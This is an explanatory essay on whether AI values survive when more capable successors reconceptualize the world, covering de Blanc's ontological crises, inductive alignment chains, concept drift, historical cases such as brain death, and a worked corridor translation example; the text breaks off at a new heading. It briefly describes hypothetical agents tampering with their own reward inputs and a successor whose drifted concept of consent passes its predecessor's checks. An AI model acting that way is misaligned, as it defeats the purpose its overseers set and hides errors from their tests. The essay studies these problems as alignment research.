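# Whether Values Survive When More Capable AI Successors Reconceptualize the World

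## What it means for a value to outlast the concepts it was stated in

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. People state what they want using concepts such as person, consent and honesty. An instruction not to injure a person has a fairly definite meaning for a system that sorts the world into persons and other things roughly as its designers do. But developers keep replacing their systems with more capable ones, which may describe the world in other terms, and then it is unclear what the old instruction means.

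Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives a small example of the problem. An agent that knows only classical physics must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its physics, temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent can score any state of the world from the motion of its atoms. Then a quantum model replaces the classical one. Atoms are no longer among the basic objects, they have no sharp boundaries, and the new model may not mention them. The scoring rule takes atomic motions as input, and the new model does not supply them.

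Here, an ontology is the set of things, properties and states an agent uses to model the world, and an ontology shift is a change from one ontology to another. An agent is in an ontological crisis when its goal refers to an ontology it has stopped using. De Blanc argues that the agent cannot plan until it resolves the crisis, because it cannot rank the outcomes of its actions. An agent in crisis might show no visible distress and carry on with a makeshift reading of its goal.

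De Blanc considers two ways the designers could avoid these problems and finds both unsatisfactory. The first is to define the goal in terms of the agent's raw inputs, since a thermometer reading is the same reading under any physics. Marcus Hutter did this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes the reward signal arriving on one of its input channels. But the designers care about the region, and the signal is only a proxy for it that a clever agent might tamper with. The second is to freeze the agent's ontology, but an agent that can never revise its model of the world is not very powerful.

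Temperature itself came through the quantum revolution rather well. Physicists now define it by how a system spreads over its energy levels, and an instruction to keep a room at 20 degrees means in practice what it always did. Somebody had to work that definition out, though. Until someone supplies a translation the goal is undefined, and the example leaves open how often a good translation exists. (De Blanc's own proposal was to search automatically for the map from new states to old ones under which the two models best imitate each other.)

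### The inductive argument

De Blanc's agent upgrades itself, whereas in current practice a developer trains a new system with the old system's help. Here, a successor is a more capable AI system that an earlier one partly builds, trains or checks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents working without human help finished 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for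 training the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

AI systems have begun to do some alignment work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods and data to address ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' strongest methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted.

Some plans for aligning very capable systems lean heavily on this kind of help. People cannot reliably judge the work of a system far beyond them, but they may be able to judge one slightly beyond them, which can judge the next one, and so on up. Put as an argument by induction, the reasoning runs:

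1. Generation 0 is aligned.
2. If generation *n* is aligned, and helps to build and check generation *n*+1, then generation *n*+1 is aligned.
3. Therefore every generation is aligned.

The second line is the inductive step, and nearly all the dispute is about it. *Disagreement with Paul* (Stuart Armstrong, 2018) examines this step in a scheme of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's, in which each AI checks that the next is still aligned with human preferences, with a human at the bottom of the chain. Armstrong grants that this sounds doable, because a "nice" system can presumably tell whether its successor is nice. But he worries that a system may be nice only because it lacks power or because certain policies have never occurred to it, which gives no assurance about a successor that has the power and does think of the policies. Christiano responded by building the induction into the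 definition, so that an aligned system takes no unaligned actions and also assesses its successor in a way that preserves alignment, including the preservation itself. Armstrong agrees that alignment in this sense passes from one generation to the next, but he doubts that people could ever establish that generation 0 has it.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Gordon Seidoh Worley supposed that alignment survives each step with probability 99.9 percent. If the steps are independent, the probability that it survives all of them is about 99 percent for ten steps, 90 percent for a hundred, and 37 percent for a thousand. Smaller steps make each check easier, but more steps are needed.

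### The hidden premise

Worley's arithmetic concerns how often the inductive step fails. A separate weakness is that the argument uses "aligned" as if it had the same meaning throughout.

A system is "aligned-0" if it acts well by certain values as generation 0 understands them, "aligned-1" if it acts well by them as generation 1 understands them, and so on. Generation 0 checks generation 1 with the only concepts it has, so a successful check shows that generation 1 is aligned-0. Generation 1 then checks generation 2 with its own concepts, which may differ, so a successful check shows that generation 2 is aligned-1. The people at the start of the chain wanted aligned-0 systems. To conclude that generation 2 is aligned-0, they also need the premise that a system which is aligned-1 is aligned-0, and they need a similar premise at every later link.

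Such a chain can break even if every check is flawless by the checker's own standards and neighbors in the chain differ only slightly. A word's meaning can drift in the same way over centuries, even though every generation of speakers understood its parents.

The obvious fix is to hold every generation to aligned-0. Generation 0 cannot do all the judging, because it cannot judge generation 5, which is why people wanted a chain. Generation 5 could in principle judge by generation 0's concepts instead, but only if it has kept a usable copy of them and that copy gives answers in situations generation 0 never imagined.

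Armstrong doubts that such answers exist. In *ALBA*, a post on another of Christiano's proposals, he considers a reward function that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones people can think up. A more capable agent can bring about circumstances outside that range, where nothing determines what would count as a match. Armstrong concludes that it makes no sense to speak of an agent staying "aligned" as its capacity grows, because "aligned" has no definition apart from capacity.

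One reply is to simplify the definition, so that an agent of any capacity is aligned if it is doing its best to do what people want. Rohin Shah's response to Armstrong is in this spirit. Shah suggests that early systems in the chain need not maximize any fixed utility function. They could want to help, know that they do not know how best to do so, and therefore ask people and defer to them. This definition depends on fewer concepts, since "harm" and "consent" may now change freely provided that "what these people want" still refers to the same thing. But it still depends on wanting, a concept from everyday human psychology. A successor with a much finer model of people might find several things where its predecessor found one, such as what they ask for and what they would ask for after a month's thought.

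### Same words, same concept, same verdicts

Whether a value has survived depends on what one wants to survive. Suppose a hospital runs its archive with an AI system under the rule that it may release a patient's records only with the patient's consent. One might want to preserve the wording of the rule, the system's internal concept of consent, or the verdicts, release or withhold, that follow in particular cases. In a neural network, the internal concept is some pattern of activity, which in generation 0 tracks whether the patient understood the request and agreed freely. "Consent" can be called a value-relevant concept, one that people use to state a value.

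A rule's wording can survive when the value it expressed does not. Suppose an AI system, generation 0, and its successor, generation 1, both follow the rule "Release a patient's records only with the patient's consent." Generation 1 learned about consent mostly from paperwork, so it treats a patient as having consented if a signature is on file. When a patient has signed under heavy sedation, generation 1 releases records that generation 0 would have withheld.

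Now suppose that generation 0 had tested generation 1 beforehand, using only cases in which everyone who signed the form had also understood it. The signature concept and the understanding concept agree on all of these cases, so the wording and verdicts would seem to have survived, and the test would not reveal that the concept had changed. The difference would appear only when a sedated patient signed the form without understanding it.

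The concept can also survive while the verdicts change. Suppose generation 2 has the same concept of consent as generation 0 but is better at reading people, and it infers from a patient's questions that she mistook the consent form for an insurance waiver. It withholds her records, where generation 0 would have released them. Most people would say that generation 2 still holds the value and is applying it with better information. If the same rule is translated into Portuguese, the concept and the verdicts may both stay the same even though all the words change.

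The wording is the easiest of these to preserve, and it hardly matters for the inductive argument. An overseer can compare verdicts directly, but only in cases the overseer is able to judge. The concept settles the other cases, which are the ones people want a more capable successor for. However, generation 1's error and generation 2's improvement can look the same to generation 0, because in both cases the successor disagrees with it about a patient who signed.

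### Refined, split, merged, dropped

Some changes of concept are harmless. John Wentworth, who works on a mathematical theory of concepts, gives an example in the discussion under *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*. When people saw through a microscope that wood consists of cells, they still thought the things in the forest were trees, and a rule against felling trees went on protecting the same objects. Finer vocabularies work the same way, since a language with many words for kinds of snow still counts each kind as snow. In a refinement like this, every new category falls inside exactly one old category, so an instruction stated in the old categories can always be translated into the new ones.

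A split is harder, because one concept becomes several and it isn't clear which one the old instruction referred to. A commenter in the same discussion gives an example. American law traditionally gave landowners control of their land and everything above it, without limit. The airplane raised the question of whether a farmer could forbid flights over the farm. The law eventually separated the ground from the sky, leaving landowners in control of the ground and letting planes fly over it. The commenter's explanation is that ownership existed to serve certain purposes, and when it obstructed fast travel, which people also valued, they redrew it to accommodate both. If that is right, values help determine how people redraw the concepts that other values depend on, and a successor whose priorities differed slightly from its predecessor's could be expected to draw the new line in a slightly different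 place.

In the reverse case, two concepts merge into one. A cult might sacrifice to the evening star and shun the morning star, then learn from its astronomers that both are Venus. Each practice still makes sense on its own, but the two now conflict.

Sometimes a new theory drops a concept entirely. Eighteenth-century chemists held that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, and that air full of it can support neither flame nor breath. A physician of the time might sensibly have ordered attendants to keep the phlogiston in a sickroom low. Phlogiston does not exist, but an attendant who has learned modern chemistry can follow the order fairly well by keeping the oxygen up, and will open the window on much the same occasions. Most of the verdicts survive the loss of the concept, which is a better result than the landowner got from a concept that formally survived. De Blanc's atoms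 fall somewhere between dropping and refinement, since they are no longer basic objects but can be recovered, with work, as patterns in what replaced them.

### Two measures, and the main hope

Researchers mostly measure how much of a concept has survived with two quantities from information theory. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, measured in bits. For outcomes with probabilities *p*, it is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p*. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 about 0.08 bits, and a two-headed coin zero. Conditional entropy is the entropy left in one variable once another is known. If a truthful friend has seen the coin and reports the result, none is left. Likewise, if a successor's classification of a case leaves almost no entropy in its predecessor's, anyone who knows the new classification can nearly always work out the old one.

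KL divergence measures how badly one probability distribution, *q*, approximates another, *p*. It is the sum of *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) over all outcomes. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, someone who thinks it is fair has a divergence of about 0.53 bits, and someone who has the odds right has zero. De Blanc scores his translations by KL divergence. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) also uses KL divergence to bound how far one agent's concepts can fail to determine another's. Their standard example of a concept that carries over, a "natural latent", is the temperature of a gas.

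The main hope for the missing premise is that it might hold without anyone enforcing it. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that many different minds in the same world come to use roughly the same high-level concepts. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides it into three claims: that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself; that the concepts of everyday human thought are such summaries; and that a wide variety of learning systems will arrive at approximately the same ones. The hypothesis bears on values because people care about trees, cars and other people, and not directly about the quantum states underneath, so what they value depends on the concepts they use. If the hypothesis holds for person, harm and consent, generation 5 will have roughly the same concepts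 of them as generation 0, whether or not anyone passed them down.

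## How human values have fared when people's concepts changed

AI systems have too short a history to show whether their values would survive a change of concepts. Over their long history, people have replaced many of their concepts and gone on caring about things. This evidence is observational, and it is limited because there was no control group and most surviving accounts come from people who had already adopted the new concept.

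### Solid objects and heat

People ordinarily think of a solid object as full of matter all the way through. In the early twentieth century, physicists found that nearly all of an atom's mass sits in a tiny nucleus. In 1928 the astronomer Arthur Eddington told the public that he was writing at two tables, one familiar and solid, the other mostly empty space with electric charges rushing about in it. He took the second to be the real one. The philosopher Susan Stebbing replied that people learn what "solid" means from things like tables and floorboards, so anyone who denies that a floorboard is solid takes away the only meaning the word has. Nobody's conduct depended on who was right. For example, a rule against smashing a neighbor's table protected the same tables before and after Eddington made his claim.

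The concept of heat changed more drastically. Antoine Lavoisier's 1789 chemistry textbook lists heat among the elements under the name caloric, a weightless fluid that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones and could not be created or destroyed. By the 1860s most physicists had abandoned caloric and thought heat was energy in the motion of a body's particles. Friction could produce this energy and engines could use it up. People still wanted to keep their houses warm and avoid burns. Much of the engineering survived too. In 1824 Sadi Carnot used the caloric theory to show that the temperatures an engine works between limit the work it can get out of heat. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson rebuilt the proof without caloric around 1850, and engineers still use the limit.

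These values changed so little partly because nobody had stated them in terms of the theory. A person can want not to be burnt without holding any view on what heat is. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) offers a more general explanation, which is that people never replaced their old concepts with the new ones. In daily life they still divide the world into themselves, other people and "dumb matter", and their values apply to those categories. When they need better predictions, they use a formula from physics and then return to the old categories. Dai considers this clever because it lets people avoid having to specify which movements of particles amount to pain.

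But this workaround postpones the problem. Dai points out that nobody knows how to restate human values in terms of the states of a physical model, and there may be no principled way to do it. He also doubts that the workaround will last into a future where people have many running copies of themselves or merge into group minds.

If Dai is right, the survival of everyday values after atomic theory is weaker evidence about AI successors than it seems, because people added the new ontology to their old one instead of replacing it. A successor might do the same. In *Value Systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that even a superintelligent system will have a layered model of the world, as people do, with concepts at many scales. A successor that discarded its everyday concepts would be doing something no human community has done.

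### Death after the ventilator

People had to revise their concept of death. For most of history, someone whose heart and breathing stopped lost all brain function within minutes, so it hardly mattered which of these signs a physician used. In *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), an ad hoc committee of the Harvard Medical School called the heartbeat criterion "sufficiently accurate" for those times.

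Judges thought the question of when a person is dead was settled. The Harvard committee describes a 1958 Arkansas case about a couple in a car crash. Hugh Smith died at the scene, and Lucy Smith died in hospital seventeen days later without waking. A petitioner argued that, according to modern medicine, they had died at the same time because both had lost the power to will at the same instant. The state's supreme court refused to hear evidence for this and held that someone who is breathing is not dead, even if unconscious.

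Mechanical ventilators reopened the question of when a person is dead, because they can keep a heart beating in a body whose brain has permanently stopped. They produced a kind of patient that people had never had to classify under the old concept of death, even though no theory of biology had changed. Armstrong expects the same trouble from capable agents that bring about circumstances nobody had in mind.

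Surgeons began transplanting hearts in December 1967. In the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018), Truog recalls people asking whether the donors were dead when surgeons took their hearts, or whether the removal killed them. Early in 1968 Henry Beecher persuaded the dean of the medical school to set up the committee.

Its report gives two reasons for wanting a new criterion. Patients whose hearts beat but whose brains were irreversibly damaged placed a great burden on families, hospitals and others who needed the beds, and obsolete criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs. Both are practical reasons for changing the criterion, and neither shows that the old one was wrong. The committee did say that an organ with no possibility of working again is for practical purposes dead, but it offered hardly any argument that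 a person whose brain is dead is dead. As Truog remarks, it isn't obvious that someone who will never wake up has died.

To be declared brain-dead, a patient had to show no response to any stimulus, no movement, no reflexes, and no effort to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat brain-wave recording served as confirmation, and physicians had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later with the same results. The committee also wanted physicians to declare death before turning off the ventilator, because otherwise they would be turning it off on someone the law still counted as alive. The rule against killing patients kept its wording and force, but it protected slightly fewer people.

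The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the American states, wrote two criteria for death into the Uniform Determination of Death Act in 1980, and a presidential commission published the case for the Act in 1981. Under the Act, a person is dead after the irreversible loss either of circulation and breathing or of "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Most states adopted it nearly word for word. The neurologist James Bernat recounts in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (2023) that he and his colleagues objected at once. They thought the law should have a single criterion, the loss of the brain's functions, and two tests for it, depending on whether a machine was supporting the patient's breathing.

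A person's death affects when doctors may stop treatment, when heirs inherit and when an assault becomes a homicide. When the signs of death occurred together, one event settled all these questions. Once the signs could occur separately, legislators could have given each question its own criterion, as people already do to some extent, since nobody buries a body with a beating heart. Legislators instead kept one legal definition of death that could be met in two ways. That may well have been sensible, but the concept of death that people held in 1950 didn't require it, so legislators had to choose.

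The decision has not stayed settled either:

- British doctors look for the loss of brainstem function, which almost always gives the same verdict as the American whole-brain standard but can differ when a catastrophe destroys the brainstem and spares the rest.
- Bernat cites studies in which up to half of the patients who passed the standard American tests for brain death still had some hormone secretion from the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. The tests count these patients as dead and the plain words of the Act do not.
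- The Act also requires "irreversible" loss, which suggests that nobody could restore the function. The usual tests show only that it is permanent, meaning that it will not restart by itself and nobody will try to restart it. The executive director of the presidential commission's staff later told Bernat that the drafters had used the two words interchangeably.

Surgeons can now restore blood flow inside a donor's body after declaring death from a stopped heart, which makes it harder to call the loss of circulation irreversible. *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (Stein, 2026) reports that new guidelines meant to protect donors in a procedure that keeps blood flowing through the organs have left bioethicists with troubling questions. Everyone in the dispute says they accept the dead donor rule, which forbids surgeons to take vital organs from living people.

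In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission began revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act. One draft would have replaced the Act's requirement that all brain functions be lost with a requirement of permanent coma, loss of spontaneous breathing and loss of brainstem reflexes. A Catholic bioethics center and the US bishops' conference objected that this would change the standard from whole-brain death to partial brain death (NCBC and USCCB 2023). Scientific American reports that the commission paused the work indefinitely in fall 2023 because it feared that views on death were too diverse for states to adopt a revision widely.

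*The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary in the Hastings Center Report, argues that the concept of brain death lost part of its original justification because of a scientific mistake. The original drafters of the definition believed that the brain holds the body's functions together, so that the body soon dies once the brain does. In fact, biological life can continue for years after a diagnosis of brain death. Hospitals kept applying the concept, but some families still refuse it. *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny* (Ma, June 2026) describes how a two-year-old's parents sued to stop a hospital from even testing for brain death.

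### Gods and selves

Some goals lose their object when concepts change. The entry *Ontological crisis* on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, gives loss of faith in God as the clear human example. Dai disagrees, arguing that a world of gods, oneself, other people and dumb matter is not very different from the same world without gods, and that both are far from a world of particles. A commenter on his post replied that this depends on how much weight the gods carried. If God's displeasure outranked every other consideration, a person who stopped believing would be guided entirely by ones that had never been decisive.

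A change in concepts can leave a goal with no equivalent, as happened with the English chantries. Late medieval people who could afford it left money for priests to sing masses that would shorten the donor's time in purgatory. Protestant reformers denied that purgatory existed, and in 1547 Parliament dissolved the chantries and gave their property to the Crown, which spent some of it on schools. The government also wanted the money, and many parishioners still believed in purgatory. But for anyone who accepted the new doctrine, no use of the money could achieve what the donor had wanted, even if a school was a decent use of it by the reformers' values.

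The idea of a fixed self gives a less tidy result. Ngo's *Science-Informed Normativity* (2022) describes an egoist who comes to accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that being the same person over time is a matter of degree. The egoist no longer has a single "future self" to look after, and Ngo thinks a reasonable one would begin to care somewhat about people who are partly them. That reasoning seems right, but Shaun Nichols and colleagues found a different pattern when they surveyed Hindus, Westerners and several groups of Buddhists for *Death and the Self* (2018). Tibetan monks denied the continuity of the self more strongly than anyone, and the researchers expected them to fear death less and be more generous. Instead, the monks feared death more than any other group and were the least willing to give up a little of their own life to extend someone else's. Their stated view of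 the self had changed, but their judgments had not changed with it. Perhaps they still relied on the everyday concept of a self, just as people kept using the everyday concept of a table after physics redescribed tables.

### Which values are stable?

Ngo (2022), in *Which Values Are Stable Under Ontology Shifts?*, worries that few human values will fit naturally into a much more sophisticated ontology. He argues that evolution gave people drives that stood in for reproductive success, and that people learned heuristics for satisfying those drives, then came to value the heuristics for their own sake. Heuristics are messy and work within limits, so a better understanding of the world tends to dissolve them. He gives the example of someone who disapproves of betting, then learns that every action under uncertainty is a kind of bet, and so finds it hard to keep objecting to bets as such.

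The argument is good, but its example is doubtful. One commenter replied that buying groceries is clearly not betting, whatever a decision theorist says, and that it is still worth distinguishing low-risk cases from high-risk ones. Stebbing made the same kind of reply to Eddington. Happiness is a harder case. Ngo suspects that a complete understanding of minds might leave little room for the concept. Another commenter objected that happiness is a legitimate part of useful models of people, and that he did not want anyone to model him without it. On this view, a person's values include preferences about which concepts others should use to describe that person, and a successor would violate those preferences by dropping the concept of happiness.

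A third commenter, Thane Ruthenis, denied that there was anything to worry about. Ruthenis argued that someone faced with losing their belief in God either values faith itself and will refuse to change their mind, values something that came with it, such as a sense of purpose, and can pursue that directly, or values having a true picture of the world and has just improved it. Ruthenis compared this to a child who comes home to find that his mother has not baked the promised cake, and who is disappointed but still has the same values.

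The comparison works for cake, which the child can want whether or not it exists. It is less convincing for a believer who thinks things are good only because God wills them. Ruthenis also suggests that perhaps values just are whatever survives a shift. By that definition no shift could destroy a value, because anything lost would not have counted as one, and the reformers could not have frustrated any value the chantry donors held. But people who ask whether a successor will keep their values mean the values they have now.

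*Science-Informed Normativity* asks how much closer together or further apart people end up when they restate their values in a better ontology. Parfit's egoist moves toward the altruist, but Ngo describes two people who start with almost the same value and diverge. Both make sacrifices to avoid coercing others, and both come to see each mind as a group of parts with different aims. One now worries about the part that bullies the others with guilt, while the other decides that coercion only ever meant coercing someone else. Neither is unreasonable. The disputes about death look much more like this divergence than like the egoist's move toward the altruist.

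### What survives a change of theory

Philosophers of science have argued for sixty years about a similar question concerning knowledge rather than values. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) argued that scientists on either side of a revolution can use the same word for different things. Before Copernicus, "planet" included the sun and the moon but not the Earth. Mass is conserved in Newton's physics but can turn into energy in Einstein's. Kuhn called such theories incommensurable, meaning that no neutral language can express both without loss. He later narrowed the claim to small clusters of terms that people have to learn together, such as the vocabulary of phlogiston.

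Kuhn thought historians could learn phlogiston chemistry like a foreign language and reason in it, even if they could not translate every sentence into modern terms. This slightly strengthens the inductive argument, because an AI successor might similarly keep its predecessor's concept of consent and use it to answer questions, even if it could not adequately define the concept in its own terms.

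Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) argued against the view that a theory's success shows its objects are real. Laudan listed a dozen theories that were successful in their day but whose central objects scientists no longer believe in, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humors of medicine, phlogiston, caloric and the light-carrying ether. He said he could extend the list almost indefinitely. An AI system's concept of harm might predict human judgments extremely well today, but, as with caloric, that success alone would not show that the concept refers to something real.

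John Worrall's *Structural Realism* (1989) accepts Laudan's list but argues that parts of the old theories survived. In the 1820s, Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects and how much passes into it, taking light to be a vibration in an elastic ether. James Clerk Maxwell's theory replaced the vibration with electric and magnetic fields, and later physicists dropped the ether, yet Fresnel's equations passed into the new theory unchanged. Worrall concluded that theories often get the relations between things right while being wrong about what the things are. He admitted that equations usually don't carry over unchanged, and more often survive as approximations that hold under certain conditions.

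This explains quite a lot of the human record. Wanting a warm room depends only on relations that caloric and moving particles share, such as what flows where and what a thermometer reads, and so it came through. The chantry donor's goal depended on purgatory being there. The trouble is that few value-relevant concepts resemble Fresnel's. Nobody has an equation for consent, so it is hard to say in advance which relations a successor would have to preserve. (The mathematical work on shared concepts is in part an attempt to say exactly that.)

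### How far people resemble successors

The human record may make the prospects for AI systems look better than they are. Eddington's readers changed their picture of matter but otherwise stayed the same, and they still got hungry and felt pain when they walked into a table. Ngo observes in *Science-Informed Normativity* that instincts and emotions, which do much to determine people's values, work with a more primitive ontology than the rest of the brain. De Blanc likewise notes that people are driven partly by reinforcement, a kind of goal that stays defined however their theories change. A developer can change a successor's design, training data and reward signal all at once, and then nothing comparable keeps its values stable while its concepts change. Successors do learn from much the same human writing as their predecessors, which provides some stability, but reading about pain constrains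 values less than feeling it.

People also change their concepts slowly and together, whereas AI developers replace their leading models within months. Courts, bishops, surgeons and grieving parents have all influenced what counts as death, and the question is still unsettled 58 years after the Harvard report.

Ngo, however, describes the recasting of values as a trade-off between making them simpler and keeping the ones you already have, which he calls conservatism. He expects early general AI systems to be more conservative than people, because a human brain is much smaller and learns from much less data, and so has more need to simplify. This is a reasonable guess about the pressure to simplify, but it leaves open how a system would behave when its old concept no longer settled a case.

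The closest human comparison to a succession of AI systems is a succession of generations. A commenter on Ngo's post about stable values argued that medieval believers were never persuaded to value human beings without immortal souls. Instead, they died and were replaced by people who called themselves by the same names but had a different concept of a human being. Kuhn quotes the physicist Max Planck's similar claim that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. AI systems replace one another in a similar way, except that the old generation helps train the new one and then largely drops out of use.

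The people who come after a conceptual change also judge it. By the reformers' standards, ending the chantries, which funded masses for the dead, was no loss. The Harvard committee that proposed the brain-death standard called the older criteria of death obsolete. Ngo calls the shifts he discusses improvements and relies on readers to share that intuition, as most modern readers will. Bernat has lectured on brain death to both neurologists and philosophers. He finds that nearly all the neurologists, who learned the concept in training, accept it, while the philosophers criticize it heavily.

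The choice of examples adds to the bias. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, notes that writers on the subject usually pick crises that seem to have a fairly obvious right resolution. It seems obvious partly because the writers live after the crisis was resolved. The loss from the changed concept of death is easier to see because people who hold the older concept are still alive and can go to court. An AI developer could similarly keep old models running to check what a value used to mean, which would help in cases the old models could understand.

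## Translating a goal from an old world model to a new one

People have mostly reinterpreted their values without a written procedure, but an artificial agent always has one, even if only by accident, because its program determines what its old goal will mean under its new model. De Blanc describes a procedure precisely enough to run on a small example, and more can be learned about translation from that example than he concluded.

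### The map from new states to old ones

De Blanc's agent uses a finite state model, in which the world is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the world moves to a new state that depends on the action and partly on chance, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. The model consists entirely of probability tables. For each action, a transition matrix *T* gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. An output matrix *A* gives the probability of each observation in each state.

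The agent's utility function, *U*, scores every state of the old model, O₀, but no state of the new one, O₁. De Blanc repairs this with a translation map, φ, from new states to old ones. The agent scores a new state by finding the corresponding old state and looking up its score, which makes the combined function *U*∘φ. The map can also be probabilistic. If a new state has a 0.7 probability of mapping to an old state that scores 1 and a 0.3 probability of mapping to one that scores 0, the new state scores 0.7.

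The translation then depends on finding a good map φ between the two models' states. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the models' structure, not on how their states are labeled. If the models differ only in their labels, φ should match their states exactly, and if the models are nearly the same, it should do so nearly exactly. He expects the models to resemble each other fairly well, since both describe the same reality.

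He makes this measurable by asking each model to simulate the other. For this he needs a second map from old states to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. Suppose the agent is in some new state and considers an action. It can translate the state into the old model with φ, let the old model predict the result, and translate the prediction back with φ⁻¹. The answer should agree with what the new model predicts directly. The old model's predictions should likewise agree with a detour through the new one, and the two models should expect the same observations. De Blanc scores each disagreement by KL divergence, and his program looks for the pair of maps that makes this total as small as possible:

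Σ over actions [ D(T₁ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁φ⁻¹) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here D adds up the divergences of the matrices' columns. (The formula printed in the paper has extra factors in the last two terms, which make the matrices the wrong size to compare. This version follows de Blanc's description in words.)

### Four squares that turn out to be five

The agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

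De Blanc's program started from random maps and made small changes that reduced the total. It got stuck at several different solutions, and the best of ten runs produced this φ:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the old corridor match the ends of the new one, and the new middle square is about half old square 2 and half old square 3. The original goal gives old square 4 a score of 1 and the others 0, so the translated goal, shown in the bottom row of the table, gives the new right end 1 and the other squares 0. The agent should walk to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would have told it to do.

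De Blanc stops there, but he chose a goal that was hard to mistranslate. If the goal were instead to stand on the third square, the translated goal would be the third row, (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0). The agent would then aim for the fourth square and get about half credit for the new middle square.

In the old corridor, the third square was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor these are different squares, and the map favors the one next to the right end. If the programmer chose the third square because a lamp hangs there, two steps from the left end, the agent will stand in the unlit square beside it. Neither model includes the lamp, so searching for a better φ could not have revealed the error.

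Other goals follow by the same multiplication:

| Goal in the old corridor | Scores of the five new squares |
|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Stand on the third square | 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0 |
| Stand anywhere except the ends | 0, 1, 0.999, 1, 0 |
| The farther right the better (0, 1, 2, 3) | 0, 1, 1.495, 2, 3 |

Three of these goals come through in good order. The agent can see the ends, so a goal about the ends, or about avoiding them, is tied to something that both models have to respect. The order of the squares survives too, because both models need it to predict where a step leads. "The third square" depends on where the old model happened to divide a stretch of corridor that looks the same throughout, and the new model divides it elsewhere. Goals tied to distinctive features survive, and goals tied to arbitrary divisions blur. (The theorems on natural latents try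 to say which features are distinctive in general.)

Under this method, a value-relevant concept is safe to the extent that it affects the models' predictions. The concept of a person surely does, but if a system mostly predicts paperwork, the difference between willing and grudging consent may have very little effect on its predictions.

De Blanc remarks that translating there and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is true at the ends of the corridor but less true in the middle. Old square 3 comes back as itself with a probability of 0.86 and as old square 2 with a probability of 0.14. The new middle square comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.28, and otherwise nearly always as one of its neighbors. The simulations have the same weakness. If the agent steps right from new square 2, it arrives at square 3, but translating through the old model puts it on square 4 with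 a probability of 0.72. No choice of φ can fix this, because the old corridor has only four squares and is one step shorter than the new one.

Small losses like these matter to the inductive argument because they add up. Suppose a line of successors keeps switching between the four-square and five-square models, with each successor translating the goal it received. After one round trip, a goal of standing on the third square scores that square 0.86 and the second square 0.13. After ten round trips, the scores are about 0.48 and 0.43, so the goal barely distinguishes the two squares, even though every translation used the best map de Blanc found. The right end still scores 1.

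The solution is to translate from the original goal each time, as de Blanc proposes. In his plan, a programmer states the goal once, in an ontology the programmer understands. Before anyone turns the agent on, software translates the goal into every ontology the agent might adopt. This requires listing the possible ontologies in advance, and nobody can list the concepts of successors that do not exist yet.

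De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it requires too much computation for large ontologies. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, but developers regularly give new AI systems new kinds of input and tools. And nobody has transition matrices for a large neural network. *General agents contain world models* (2025) offers an algorithm that recovers the dynamics of an environment from a capable agent's choices, which may help with debugging. But the algorithm gives the probabilities of moving between states that the experimenter has already named, so it does not show how the agent itself divides up the world.

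### Goals stated over sensory input

A goal stated in terms of an agent's sensors needs no translation if the sensors stay the same. But de Blanc objected that sensor input is only a proxy for what the designers want. For example, an agent that maximizes pictures of diamonds could build a device that takes over its webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) keeps the sensors but uses them only as evidence. His agent infers a model of its environment from its interactions and computes its utility from that model, so it gains nothing by tampering with its own camera. This deals with the tampering but brings back the translation problem. Because the agent has to learn the model, its designers cannot point to a particular part of it beforehand. They can only write specifications, and something must match these to structures in whatever model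 the agent learns, then match them again each time the agent replaces its model.

### A goal as simple as diamonds

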